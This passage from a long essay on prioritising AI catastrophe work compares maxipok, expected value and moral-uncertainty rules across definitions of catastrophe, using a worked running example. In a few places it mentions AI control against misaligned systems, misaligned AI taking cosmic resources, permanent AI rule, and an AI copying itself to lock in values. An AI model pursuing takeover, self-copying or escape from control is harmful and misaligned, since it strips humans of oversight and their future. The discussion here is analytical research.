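Riché treats *C* as a constant, assuming that humanity's success at alignment is no evidence about anyone else's. The value of each kind of work is the gain in *U* per unit of probability it shifts. Preventing extinction raises *S* without changing *p*, which is worth *p* − *C*. Stopping misaligned AI from spreading through space is worth *C*, because it leaves the resources to civilisations that might use them well. Making an Earth-originating civilisation more likely to be aligned, without making it more likely to exist, is worth 1.

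In the optimistic scenario, alignment succeeds with probability 0.5. An aligned civilisation is certain to spread through space, and a misaligned one does so half the time. *S* is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and *p* is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. The results are:

| Work | Nothing recovered (r = 0) | Most recovered (r = 0.75) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preventing extinction | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Limiting the spread of misaligned AI | 0 | 0.5 |
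| Making alignment more likely | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume that every probability is equally easy to change. Riché also gives a version in which probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to move. In that version, the value of preventing extinction falls from 0.12 to 0.03, the value of limiting misaligned AI rises from 0 to 0.12, and the value of making alignment more likely stays at 0.22, still the highest of the three.

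Preventing extinction loses three-quarters of its value here but stays positive, so only its ranking against limiting misaligned AI has reversed. A change of sign requires a more specific intervention. Suppose a policy makes an Earth-originating civilisation one percentage point more likely, and a fraction *q* of that increase comes from aligned civilisations. By Riché's formula, the policy changes *U* by *q* − *C* points. If nothing is recovered, *C* is 0 and the policy can't do harm. If *C* is 0.5, the policy does harm whenever *q* is below 0.5.

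AI control might be such a policy. It tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. Early misaligned systems might be capable enough to kill everyone but too weak to survive and spread afterwards. If control stops them but does nothing for alignment, a later and stronger misaligned system might take the resources that other civilisations would have used. Campaigns for a pause and work against AI misuse raise a similar concern. But Riché thinks it "pretty unlikely" that the hypothesis would turn any of these agendas negative.

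The most important input is also very speculative. Riché gets 0.75 by multiplying two guesses, that other civilisations would recover 84% of the resources and that they would produce 90% as much value from each unit. The first figure comes from *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, which gives 64% as a conservative alternative. Both estimates assume evidential decision theory, on which people should consider what their choice indicates about the choices of others like them, including exact copies elsewhere in the universe. The post describes the claim about recovered resources as "mostly incorrect" under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes.

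The ranking of the two kinds of work changes when *r* passes 0.5, because p − C equals C at that point. The conservative figure of 64%, multiplied by 90%, gives an *r* of about 0.58, which still favours limiting misaligned AI. A firm believer in causal decision theory would put *r* far lower, so the ranking would not change. The alignment probabilities are scenario inputs rather than estimates from evidence, and the assumption that a misaligned civilisation is worth nothing is disputed.

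An adviser would also find *r* difficult to use because it mixes forecasts with values. It depends on how many civilisations exist and how far they would spread, which are questions of fact, and on whether happiness in an alien civilisation matters as much as happiness in ours, which is a moral question. Moving *r* from 0 to 0.75 could mean changing one's mind about either. To use the model to rank definitions, an adviser would first fix the forecast of recovered resources. They could then compare a definition that counts only the loss of humanity's own future with one that counts the loss of value to anybody.

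### Telling a real reversal from noise

Small errors in a forecast can make an intervention appear to change sign when it doesn't. The estimated effect of Open release under the disempowerment definition is −1, but such estimates are so uncertain that the true effect could easily be +1.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment seems to help one group of patients and harm another. They call this a *qualitative interaction*. *Analysis and interpretation of treatment effects in subgroups of patients* (1991) advises that apparent cases "should generally be disbelieved", because later trials have usually not replicated them consistently. The size of a treatment's benefit varies between groups much more often than whether it helps or harms.

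Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, explain the most widely used test for effects that reverse between groups, which Gail and Simon developed in 1985. For two groups, researchers divide each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance. They conclude that the effect reverses only if the two estimates have opposite signs and, at the usual 5% level, both are at least 1.64 standard errors from zero, so a large benefit in one group can't make up for weak evidence of harm in the other.

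Only one of the three reversals in the running example passes the test if we assume a standard error of 2 points for every gain, a figure invented for illustration. The Central project's largest gain is 10 points and its loss is 6, so the weaker effect is 3 standard errors from zero. The weaker effect for Deals with AIs is a loss of 3 points, or 1.5 standard errors, which narrowly fails. For Open release, it is a loss of 2 points, or 1 standard error, which also fails. A reversal that fails may still be real, since the test can't detect small effects when the estimates are poor.

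A reversal should also be large enough to matter. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) re-examined a trial of 1,001 patients that tested whether cooling the body during brain aneurysm surgery improved recovery. Among men, 69% of those cooled recovered well, compared with 57% of those not cooled. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%, so cooling seemed to help men and slightly harm women. The Gail–Simon test did not find a reversal, but a Bayesian analysis raised the probability of one from a prior of 16% to 64% after updating on the data.

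But that analysis counted any harm to women, however small. When Bayman and colleagues required a benefit of about 10 percentage points in one group and a harm of the same size in the other, the probability of a reversal dropped to practically zero. The remaining probability was split roughly evenly between no meaningful effect on anyone and a meaningful benefit for men only. An adviser can set a similar minimum. In the running example, if only gains and losses of at least 3 points count, the Central project and Deals with AIs still change sign, but Open release does not.

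The medical test does not carry over exactly, because men and women in a trial are separate patients, whereas an option's gains under different definitions all come from the same forecasts. An error in the extinction forecast affects all three gains at once. One version of the Gail–Simon test handles correlated estimates, but an adviser can also take many complete sets of forecasts, score each set under every definition, and count how often the sign changes by more than the minimum.

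Suppose three forecasters agree that the Central project would lower the probability of extinction by 4 percentage points and of AI rule by 6, but expect it to raise the probability of a closed human regime by 16, 12 and 8 points respectively. The project's gain under the extinction definition is +4 for all three, but under the curtailed-potential definition it is −6, −2 and +2. The sign changes in two of the three forecasts, and in only one of those is the effect at least 3 points under both definitions. Averaging the forecasts first would give a loss of 2 points under the curtailed-potential definition and hide the disagreement about the sign.

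The medical scepticism about reversals also applies only partly here. A drug usually works in much the same way in different patients, so opposite effects are surprising. An AI intervention that makes one catastrophe less likely by making another more likely will change sign if the definitions disagree about whether the second catastrophe counts and its added risk is large enough. For the Central project, the uncertain condition is whether the added risk of a closed regime exceeds the 10-point break-even. To judge that, forecasters would need evidence on how well shared control and outside checks restrain the people in charge.

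## Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

In the running example, a different option comes first under each of the three definitions of catastrophe. Those rankings already use *maxipok*, the rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome. Part of the rule's appeal is that it needs only one number per option, but someone must first decide how good a future has to be to count as acceptable.

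### Bostrom's rule of thumb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed maxipok in *Existential Risks* (2002) as, at best, a rule of thumb for setting priorities, since people have other moral aims besides preventing global disaster. Existential risks cause no suffering today, so working on them is less gratifying than working on projects with visible results, and Bostrom worried that those projects would absorb the effort.

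Bostrom called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning that an outcome only has to be good enough, and how much better it could be does not matter. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because no action can remove every risk of extinction, the worst case is always extinction, and maximin would favour whatever is most enjoyable if extinction is near.

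Nick Bostrom published his main argument for prioritising existential risk in 2003. He estimated that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even if only biological humans ever live there. He still concluded that, for a utilitarian who wants to maximise total wellbeing, reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up technology, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of it, about as much as one extra percentage point of existential risk.

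This argument compares safety with speed but not with making a surviving civilisation better, a gap that Beckstead (2013) pointed out in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. Beckstead uses "trajectory change" for any lasting change in the world's course. Preventing extinction is an extreme example. The writing of the US Constitution is a smaller one, because its drafters could easily have produced a different document and later generations have found it hard to change. Extinction would be a much bigger loss than a flawed constitution, but which problem is better to work on also depends on how easy each is to solve and how many people are already trying.

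In a 2013 paper Bostrom again presented maxipok as a rule of thumb, for people acting out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". Impersonal concern includes people who may never be born. The answer can be very different if only people alive today count, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows. The paper's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless the launch kills everyone. If the probability of that is *x*, launching immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching when

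(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. When waiting makes AI safer, the model often favours some delay. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, so the paper does not retract maxipok.

### Why the rule suits an all-or-nothing future

Suppose every possible future is worth either a high value *H* or a low value *L*. If an option gives a probability *P* of a high-value future, its expected value is

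L + P × (H − L).

Only *P* differs between options, so the option most likely to produce an acceptable outcome also has the highest expected value. The exact position of the bar doesn't matter, because the same futures clear any bar between *L* and *H*.

Bostrom described a looser version of this picture in an email that Beckstead published with the post. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If their value varies continuously, people need "a more complicated calculation". He added that extinction is clearly all-or-nothing, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time.

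The LessWrong post *Beyond Maxipok* explains how futures could split into those close to the best possible and those worth comparatively little. Coming close to the best future means getting many decisions right, which is very unlikely to happen by luck. It would take a process that makes good decisions systematically, and such a process would probably get almost everything right. Without one, most futures end up in the second group.

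Even so, the post argues that maxipok should be paired with a second target, "good reflective governance", meaning institutions able to work out what is worth doing and correct their mistakes. Nobody can see far into the future, so in practice people try to avoid the catastrophes they can foresee. A civilisation might avoid all of those and still end up under a thoughtful dictatorship that never discovers what is valuable. The post warns against designing such institutions yet, because we don't know what they need, and suggests encouraging truth-seeking and cooperation in the meantime.

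### Existential impact and trajectory impact

The most detailed case against maxipok is by MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let Px be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action *x*, and Kx the expected value of the future if that succeeds. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money. Counting a catastrophe as worth zero, the action's gain over the baseline is

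(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

An intervention's value has two parts. Its *existential impact* is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and its *trajectory impact* is the gain from making a surviving civilisation better. Maxipok is based only on the probability of catastrophe, so it leaves out trajectory impact.

Their case *Strong World Government* shows how this can go wrong. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from this source from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and make society more authoritarian. That would lower the value of the future by 5%. If a future without the government is worth 1 when humanity survives, then

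- the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- the total is −0.04.

Maxipok favours the government because a future worth 0.95 is still acceptable. Expected value favours doing without it.

In this case, the government does more harm than good if it reduces the future's value by more than 1%. Under maxipok, however, any loss is acceptable if it leaves the future above the bar. Suppose a catastrophe means losing at least 90% of the value. Maxipok would then favour a government that removed a 1% risk of extinction but reduced the future's value by 80%. It would rule out one that reduced the value by 95%, since that would itself be a catastrophe. Maxipok therefore gives the wrong answer when the loss is more than 1% but less than 90%.

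The case also assumes that the danger lasts only a century while the damage lasts forever. If there were a 1% risk in each of the next six centuries and the government removed all of it, the total risk avoided would be about 5.9%, and the 5% loss would be worth accepting.

### Three arguments that futures have two peaks

One counterexample doesn't show that maxipok usually fails, so MacAskill and Assadi examine an assumption they call *Dichotomy*. Under this assumption, the value of the future is very likely to be either near zero or very high, and no action can produce anything else. If Dichotomy is true, people can change the chance of catastrophe, and futures within each of the two groups differ little in value, then trajectory impact hardly matters.

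The first argument for Dichotomy is that good civilisations converge, so any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi's counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator could learn what is right and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

A more economic version of the argument relies on growing wealth. It describes a person's preferences as

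U = f(x) + g(y),

where *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on moral goals. The benefit of extra selfish spending shrinks quickly, while moral spending keeps its value. Very rich people would therefore spend nearly all of any extra wealth on moral goals, even if they cared about them only slightly. But some selfish desires never run out, such as wanting to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. People may also have mistaken moral goals and fill space with temples to their favourite god.

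A commenter on the paper partly defended convergence, arguing that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than serve a particular cause, might share their evidence and come to agree. The commenter recognised that this wouldn't work for people committed to different causes. Agreement would also make futures similar, but that isn't evidence that they would be good.

The second argument is that value has an upper limit. On one such view, the value of an outcome is

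V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where each *v* is one individual's wellbeing and *f* keeps rising but levels off below a maximum. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people. Intuitively, they think, it would be wrong to swap it for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If utopia is already close to the maximum, many surviving civilisations might get there.

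This works only if the limit is in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it but high enough that the world isn't already close to it. If there are many alien civilisations, humanity can change the universe's total wellbeing only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such a small change, so the limit makes little difference to what people should do.

Bad futures are a further problem for maxipok. A hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad, so there may be no limit to how bad a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that people could eventually reach about 10²² star systems. If a utopia in one solar system is already nearly as good as a future can get, the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation.

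The third argument is that the best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", is vastly better than nearly all others. Valorium might be a computer that produces as much happiness as possible from each unit of energy. On this view, a civilisation that made something else would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi test a precise version of the argument, in which typical positive uses are worth less than a thousandth as much as the best ones.

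The evidence is mixed. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. In MacAskill and Assadi's straw polls, people generally would not accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though they may simply not have wanted to die. Humans also did not evolve to be as happy as possible, so they may be poor judges of how good experience could get. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this argument.

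### Divided resources and lasting effects

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, the future may contain some of it. Different groups could settle different parts of space, and only some would use their resources well. The value of the future could then be anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum, depending on each group's share. MacAskill and Assadi think people could influence those shares before settlement begins.

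Another commenter thought that dividing space among very many groups would have the opposite effect. Suppose 10,000 independent groups each have a 30% chance of using their territory well. The share of space used well will almost certainly be within about one percentage point of 30%, so nearly all surviving futures have similar value. Preventing extinction before settlement might then matter most. However, better values or institutions before settlement could raise every group's chance to 33%, which would make the future 10% better. The commenter expected the average chance to be hard to change, but that doesn't follow from dividing space among many groups.

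MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is from uncertainty. If futures might be either two-peaked or spread out, the combined forecast puts some probability in the middle. A defender of the two-peaked view could reply that far more is at stake if that view is true, so it should dominate the decision. This reply requires a common scale for value under different moral theories. By the same reasoning, someone who gives extra weight to the view that the best uses are a thousand times better must also consider views on which they are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. If credence falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the most extreme views dominate the calculation and the expected value is not finite.

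Another defence of maxipok, which doesn't need Dichotomy, is that perhaps only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, and the effects of everything else fade over thousands of years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument supports preventing the end of human-originating civilisation, which is a narrower aim than maxipok. An AI that killed everyone could continue that civilisation, so the argument would give no reason to work on alignment.

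They also expect some smaller changes to last. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs that, once it begins, is extremely unlikely ever to end, and they think it is at least as likely this century as extinction. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, keeping backups and checking that its goals had not changed. Groups that settle distant star systems might also hold them against much stronger attackers, which would preserve the original division of space. Earlier events can also lead to lock-in. A dictator who takes power for ten years might use those years to secure twenty more, and then get AGI in time to make the regime permanent.

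A commenter doubted that an AI's values would stay fixed for so long, because new evidence could change how it understood its own goals. Comparing the AI with an old copy would detect such a change, but the AI would still have to apply old goals to situations their designers never imagined. MacAskill and Assadi's conclusion doesn't require certainty on this point, because a moderate chance of lasting effects is enough to make trajectory impact worth estimating.

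### The case for keeping maxipok

Some readers objected that the paper attacks a rule Bostrom never proposed. MacAskill and Assadi openly replace his rule of thumb with the more precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

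One commenter said that this is much stronger than anything maxipok's supporters need. A rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use, not by whether it is true. Before giving up maxipok, the commenter would want practical guidance for finding better options and some reason to expect that following it would produce better results. The paper suggests alternatives such as distributing power over AGI and encouraging moral reflection before any lock-in. It also proposes concentrating on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. But it would be hard to tell a change of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, or even from a small loss, so this category may be harder to use than maxipok.

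Bostrom anticipated part of this dispute in his reply to Beckstead, where he argued that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best" and no longer helps anyone decide. He also said that maxipok already covers many trajectory changes, because becoming permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" is an existential catastrophe. But he accepted that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that their effects on the long-term future might too.

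The commenter who defended maxipok as a rule of thumb also suggested that most lock-ins that predictably make the future worse may leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These would count as existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to avoid them. *Strong World Government*, with its 5% loss, would then be unusual. The commenter accepted some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

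Neither side has much evidence about how common moderate losses are. MacAskill and Assadi choose the 5% figure to make their example work, and the commenter's "most" is an intuition. The number of exceptions also depends on the threshold for an acceptable outcome. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes an existential catastrophe as making the future roughly as bad as extinction. With a threshold that low, many serious losses would still count as acceptable. Two people who set different thresholds can both follow maxipok and disagree about which losses they can ignore.

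There is also a political argument for the rule. Another commenter suggested that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This is a reason for governments to negotiate about catastrophe first, but it is less useful to a funder who can choose between projects without a rival's consent.

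### How the bar changes the winner

To see how much the threshold matters, suppose the four futures in the running example have illustrative values of 0 for extinction, 0.2 for permanent AI rule, 0.5 for the closed human regime and 1 for the open future. A future is acceptable if its value is at or above the threshold.

The first three columns below repeat the percentage-point gains under the extinction, disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions, because each range for the bar allows the same futures as one of those definitions. The last column shows each intervention's gain in expected value, as a percentage of the open future's value.

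| Option | Bar above 0, up to 0.2 | Bar above 0.2, up to 0.5 | Bar above 0.5 | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Central project | +4 | +10 | −6 | +0.8 |
| Deals with AIs | +5 | −3 | −2 | −0.9 |
| Open release | −2 | −1 | +4 | +1.3 |
| Transparency work | +1 | +2 | +2 | +1.8 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Central project's expected value, for example, is (−6 × 0.2) + (16 × 0.5) + (−6 × 1) = +0.8. The first term is for permanent AI rule, the second for the closed human regime and the third for the open future.

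Transparency work has the highest expected value, but it doesn't rank first under maxipok wherever the bar for an acceptable outcome is set. With a low bar, Deals with AIs ranks first because permanent AI rule counts as just as good as an open future. With a middle bar, the closed human regime counts as just as good as an open future, so the Central project ranks first by making that regime much more likely. With a high bar, the closed regime counts as no better than extinction. Open release then ranks first, even though part of its effect is to replace a future worth 0.5 with one worth nothing.

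MacAskill and Assadi's formula shows where the gains come from. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, no action gives a 90% chance of avoiding it, and the surviving futures are worth about 0.77 on average. The formula then splits each option's expected value as follows:

| Option | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Central project | +3.1 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
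| Deals with AIs | +3.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |
| Open release | −1.5 | +2.8 | +1.3 |
| Transparency work | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

The Deals with AIs intervention does the most to prevent extinction, but it makes the surviving futures so much worse that its total effect is negative. More than half of the gain from Transparency work comes from trajectory impact, which maxipok leaves out.

Ranking by expected value doesn't require a threshold for what counts as acceptable, but it does require a more exact judgement of how good each future is. If the other values stay the same, Transparency work is best only when the closed human regime is worth between 0.4 and about 0.56. Open release is best below that range, and the Central project is best above it. Maxipok requires judging only whether the regime is acceptable, which may be easier than judging whether it is worth 0.4 or 0.6.

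Maxipok and expected value no longer conflict if the futures are close to all-or-nothing in value. Suppose permanent AI rule is worth 0.01 and the closed human regime 0.02. Open release then has the highest expected value, a gain of about 3.9, and is also the best option under maxipok if the bar for an acceptable outcome is above 0.02.

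## Weighing the definitions by credence and by stakes

Maxipok uses one definition of catastrophe at a time. An adviser who is unsure which definition is right can use all three, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. According to *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), the most popular way to do this is to choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*.

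### Averaging over the definitions

An option's choiceworthiness under a moral view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is correct. In the running example we can measure it by the option's gain, in percentage points, in the chance of an acceptable outcome. The expected choiceworthiness of option A is then

E(A) = c₁ × g₁(A) + c₂ × g₂(A) + c₃ × g₃(A)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the adviser's credences in the three definitions, which add up to 1, and g₁(A), g₂(A) and g₃(A) are the option's gains under them.

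Suppose the adviser has a credence of 0.4 in the extinction definition and 0.3 in each of the disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions. These credences are illustrative, like the example's other numbers. The table shows each gain multiplied by the matching credence, and the total.

| Option | Extinction (0.4) | Disempowerment (0.3) | Curtailed potential (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
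|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Central project | +1.6 | +3.0 | −1.8 | +2.8 |
| Transparency work | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| Deals with AIs | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Open release | −0.8 | −0.3 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Central project ranks first even though the adviser has a 30% credence in a definition under which it is worse than doing nothing. More than half of its positive score comes from its 10-point gain under the disempowerment definition.

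An ordinary expected-value calculation gives the same ranking if it values an open future at 1, a closed human regime at 0.7, permanent AI rule at 0.4 and extinction at 0. Each value is the adviser's total credence in the definitions that do not count that future as a catastrophe. Someone who is 40% confident that permanent AI rule is acceptable and 60% confident that it is a catastrophe therefore ranks the options exactly like someone who is certain that it is 40% as good as an open future.

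### Why treat moral doubt like any other doubt

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should handle uncertainty about morality the same way they should handle uncertainty about facts. They start with a medical case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug cures the first condition but kills anyone with the second, and another drug does the reverse. A third drug almost completely cures either condition. The doctor should prescribe the third drug, despite knowing that one of the others would work better.

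In a moral version of the case, the doctor is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. The third again seems the sensible choice, and it would be odd to hedge against a medical mistake but not a moral one.

People also often can't tell which kind of doubt they have. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is sure it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. The doubt might be about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. An adviser could similarly be unsure whether their doubt about permanent AI rule is about what life would be like under it or about how much self-government matters. If the two kinds of doubt required different decision rules, the adviser might have to work hard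 to find out which it was before choosing anything, which MacAskill and colleagues think would be bizarre.

It makes sense to give moral claims probabilities between 0 and 1 even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who has not calculated the 1,000th digit of pi should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if the digit is 7.

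Other philosophers think a person should do what the correct morality requires, whatever their moral credences. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a diner who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally, and who doubts that animal welfare matters but thinks it might. Ordering the risotto could be morally better and could not be worse, so ordering the foie gras seems to be a mistake of some kind. If that is right, a credence can affect what a person should do even when the belief is false.

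The analogy doesn't by itself require a plain average. MacAskill and colleagues are open to giving extra weight to bad results, as long as people use the same rule for factual and moral risks.

### Following the most credible definition

A simpler rule is to pick the definition with the highest credence and ignore the others. Philosophers call the general version *My Favourite Theory*. One advantage is that it avoids difficult comparisons between gains under different definitions.

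In the running example, the adviser has most credence in the extinction definition, so this rule picks Deals with AIs. Deals beats the Central project by 1 point under that definition, 5 to 4, but trails it by 13 points under the disempowerment definition. The rule ignores the 13-point disadvantage, even though the adviser finds the two definitions almost equally credible.

Plant (2022) gives an everyday case in *Wheeling and dealing*. A diner has 40% credence in a view on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, and 60% credence in a consequentialist view on which both meat and salad are permissible. The diner would rather have the meat. Following the more credible view means ordering it, but salad seems the better choice because much more is at stake if the first view is right.

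The rule also depends on how people count views. If Plant's diner notices that the consequentialist view comes in two versions, each with a credence of 30%, the view against meat becomes the favourite. The rule then implies that the diner should order salad, even though the diner has learned nothing new about meat.

The adviser could easily run into this problem, because the extinction definition has versions too, one concerning the human species and another concerning all intelligent, sentient life from Earth. Suppose the adviser has a credence of 0.2 in each, and the four futures score the same under both. The disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions, at 0.3 each, now tie for first place, so the rule no longer selects Deals and leaves a tie between the Central project and Open release. Expected choiceworthiness does not change, because the two versions together carry the same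 weight as a single definition at 0.4.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, propose counting two views as one if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the views differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would then have a tiny credence in every view. They describe someone with a 2% credence in utilitarianism and a 1% credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The versions differ only in rare cases and all recommend the same thing today, but My Favourite Theory follows utilitarianism because no single version has as much credence. The curtailed-potential definition would split into many views in the same way, since setting the threshold for a drastic loss at 50% rather than 51% would change how some possible future is classified.

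Choosing the option that is *most likely to be best* solves the counting problem. Deals is the best option under both versions of the extinction definition, so the credences in those versions add up again. But this rule doesn't account for the size of the gains. Transparency work is not the best option under any of the three definitions, so the rule could never select it, even if every alternative carried a serious risk.

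### When avoiding one catastrophe matters more

Expected choiceworthiness needs a *common scale*, an exchange rate between gains under different definitions. The calculation above assumed that a percentage point is worth the same under each. Suppose instead that avoiding curtailed potential, if that is the right definition, matters *s* times as much as avoiding the other catastrophes if theirs are right. The scores become:

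- Central project: 4.6 − 1.8*s*
- Transparency work: 1.0 + 0.6*s*
- Deals with AIs: 1.1 − 0.6*s*
- Open release: −1.1 + 1.2*s*

The Central project ranks first when *s* is below 1.5, Transparency work when it is between 1.5 and 3.5, and Open release when it is above 3.5. An adviser who is quite sure of the credences can therefore still get the ranking wrong by misjudging *s*.

There is a good argument for setting *s* at 1. The three definitions in the example differ only in which futures they count as catastrophes. MacAskill and colleagues discuss two theories that differ in a similar way. Under both, people should maximise total welfare, but the first counts only human welfare and the second also counts animal welfare. It is natural to assume that a human life has the same value under both, and that the second theory just adds the value of animal welfare. Similarly, an adviser could assume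 that extinction is equally bad under all three definitions, and that the wider definitions add other futures that are just as bad.

People can arrive at the wider definition in different ways. MacAskill and colleagues describe Ursula, who used to think harmful acts ten times as wrong as harmful omissions and now thinks they are equally wrong. She may have decided that omissions are worse than she had thought, or that acts are less bad. Her new ranking of options is the same either way, but much more is at stake in the first case. A person who starts to count permanent dictatorship as equal to extinction may have realised how terrible dictatorship is, or may have stopped thinking of extinction as uniquely terrible. The first change suggests a higher *s* than the second.

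The ranking also depends on the reasons behind each definition. Suppose the adviser thinks that the extinction definition, if right, is right because extinction would kill everyone now alive, and that the curtailed-potential definition, if right, is right because future generations count equally. MacAskill and colleagues put the number of people alive today at 7 billion, and estimate that even a one-in-ten chance of humanity lasting as long as a typical mammal species would mean an expected 10 to 20 trillion future people. On that reasoning *s* could be above 1,000, and Open release would rank first by a wide margin.

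An adviser can narrow *s* down by considering trade-offs, as MacAskill and colleagues do for Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. At the time, saving a child's life through a malaria charity cost about $3,200. They think refusing to spend $3,200 to save a drowning child would clearly be wrong, and still wrong if the money gave only a one-in-ten chance of success. At one in a hundred they are much less sure. They infer that keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as bad. On this very rough estimate, a person with a 10% credence in Singer's view should give, while someone with a credence below 1% perhaps need not.

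In the running example, a range for *s* can be enough to choose a project. If the adviser is confident that *s* is between 0.5 and 1.4, the Central project ranks first throughout that range. Between 1 and 5, three different projects rank first depending on the value of *s*, so the adviser would have to narrow the range or use another rule.

### The view that no common scale exists

Some philosophers think the value of *s* is meaningless, not just hard to estimate. Their most general argument is that if a moral view is only a ranking of options and gambles, nothing settles how its units of value convert into another view's. An outcome is halfway in value between two others if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50/50 gamble between them. Comparing enough gambles of this kind gives the relative size of every gap in value, but it doesn't give the unit, because multiplying all of a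 view's values by ten changes none of its recommendations.

A case on which two views agree doesn't always help to set an exchange rate between their values. Suppose a utilitarian values a life by the years it contains, and a prioritarian values it by the square root of those years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Saving one of them is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, and both think saving two is worth twice as much as saving one. That suggests an exchange rate of 9 to 1. If Annie and Betty were 64 instead, saving one would still be worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, which makes the rate about 17 to 1.

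MacAskill and colleagues accept that comparisons between moral views sometimes fail, but deny that they always do. They point out that people make such comparisons all the time. For example, most people understand the claim that killing animals is much worse if animals have rights than if they don't. They also think that a moral view both ranks things and explains why they are good or bad, and that this explanation could help to settle a common unit, though they admit that philosophers don't yet agree on how. The three catastrophe definitions seem relatively easy to compare because they overlap so much, at least if the adviser accepts all of them for similar reasons.

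Someone who rejects every common scale needs another rule, such as following the most credible definition or bargaining between advocates of each definition. They could also impose a scale for the decision without claiming that it measures anything real.

### Four ways to set a scale

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi list several methods for putting different views on one scale and say there is no consensus about which is right. Four are easy to try on the running example.

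**Range scaling** makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size under every definition. Gains run from −2 to +5 under the extinction definition, a range of 7 points. The range is 13 points under the disempowerment definition and 10 under the curtailed-potential definition. The adviser divides each gain by the range for its definition, then averages the results using the credences as weights. The Central project, for instance, scores 0.4 × 4/7 + 0.3 × 10/13 − 0.3 × 6/10 = 0.28.

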